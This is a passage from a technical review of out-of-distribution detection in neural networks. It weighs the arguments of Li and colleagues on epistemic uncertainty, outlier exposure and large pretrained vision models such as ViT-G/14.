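The ideal detector is a ratio of densities that depends on both the familiar and unfamiliar sources, and a network trained only on familiar data has no information about the unfamiliar one. This is the core of their argument, but it also suggests the best reply to it. If the unfamiliar inputs in the example were centred at −2 instead of 2, the distorted model's AUROC would fall from 92.1% to 7.9%, while the accurate density would still give 85.5%. The distorted model was better only because its distortion happened to suit the location of the unfamiliar inputs. Whether an input is out of distribution has no definite best answer until someone specifies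 what other inputs might occur.

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty remains about a model's parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a Bayesian output layer on fixed features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until its performance was close to an ordinary layer's.

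This holds for models with a limited number of weights that the data can determine completely. SNGP's variance disappears in a gap between training points for the same reason. But an exact Gaussian process stays uncertain far from the data, however many examples it has elsewhere, because its assumptions let the function take any value there. The experiment therefore shows only that a rigid model can be wrongly certain away from its data.

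How much the objection matters depends on the kind of input. It matters little for a photograph of a cat in fog, because the user needs to know whether "cat" is right, and a network that recognises the cat need not report high uncertainty just because its training photographs were clear. One of the paper's language tests seems similar. BART, a pretrained language model, learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty scores then failed to flag more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so many of those confident predictions may have been correct.

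Training a network to flag unfamiliar images can make it less accurate on corrupted images of known classes. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that had changed in style or quality.

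The objection is strongest for the fox, because more examples of cats and dogs won't necessarily teach the network the features that distinguish foxes. Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

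Inputs unrelated to the task are often, but not always, easy to detect. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, the energy of a single network separated photographs of everyday objects from microscope images of bowel tissue with an AUROC of 98.3%. Random noise was harder to detect, at 92.0%. Li and colleagues could not distinguish striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs with any uncertainty score they tried.

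### Large pretrained networks

The extra features that a network keeps from broad pretraining should help most with new classes. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks of different sizes, up to ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on internet images. For each network, they trained a linear classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar examples and treated its AUROC as the best any feature-based method could achieve.

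On new classes similar to those in ImageNet, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC even with the largest network. Actual detection methods, which had no access to unfamiliar examples, did considerably worse. Selecting the right features for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap, so the features often contained the information, but it was hard to find without knowing what to look for.

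Li and colleagues call the remaining 5 points irreducible, but a linear classifier can miss differences that another detector would find. For example, if a feature is near 0 for familiar inputs and near −5 or 5 for unfamiliar ones, no linear rule can separate them, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The irreducible error could therefore be less than 5 points. The size of the gap also suggests that the choice of distance harms detection in large pretrained networks more than discarded features do.

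Pretraining also changes what the test measures. If a network was pretrained on a large part of the internet's photographs, that data probably included foxes, even if the final training set contained only cats and dogs. In that case, the network may already have learned features that represent foxes, although its output layer has no label for them. Success on such a test shows that the network can recognise when a label is missing, but not how it would respond to something also absent from its pretraining data.
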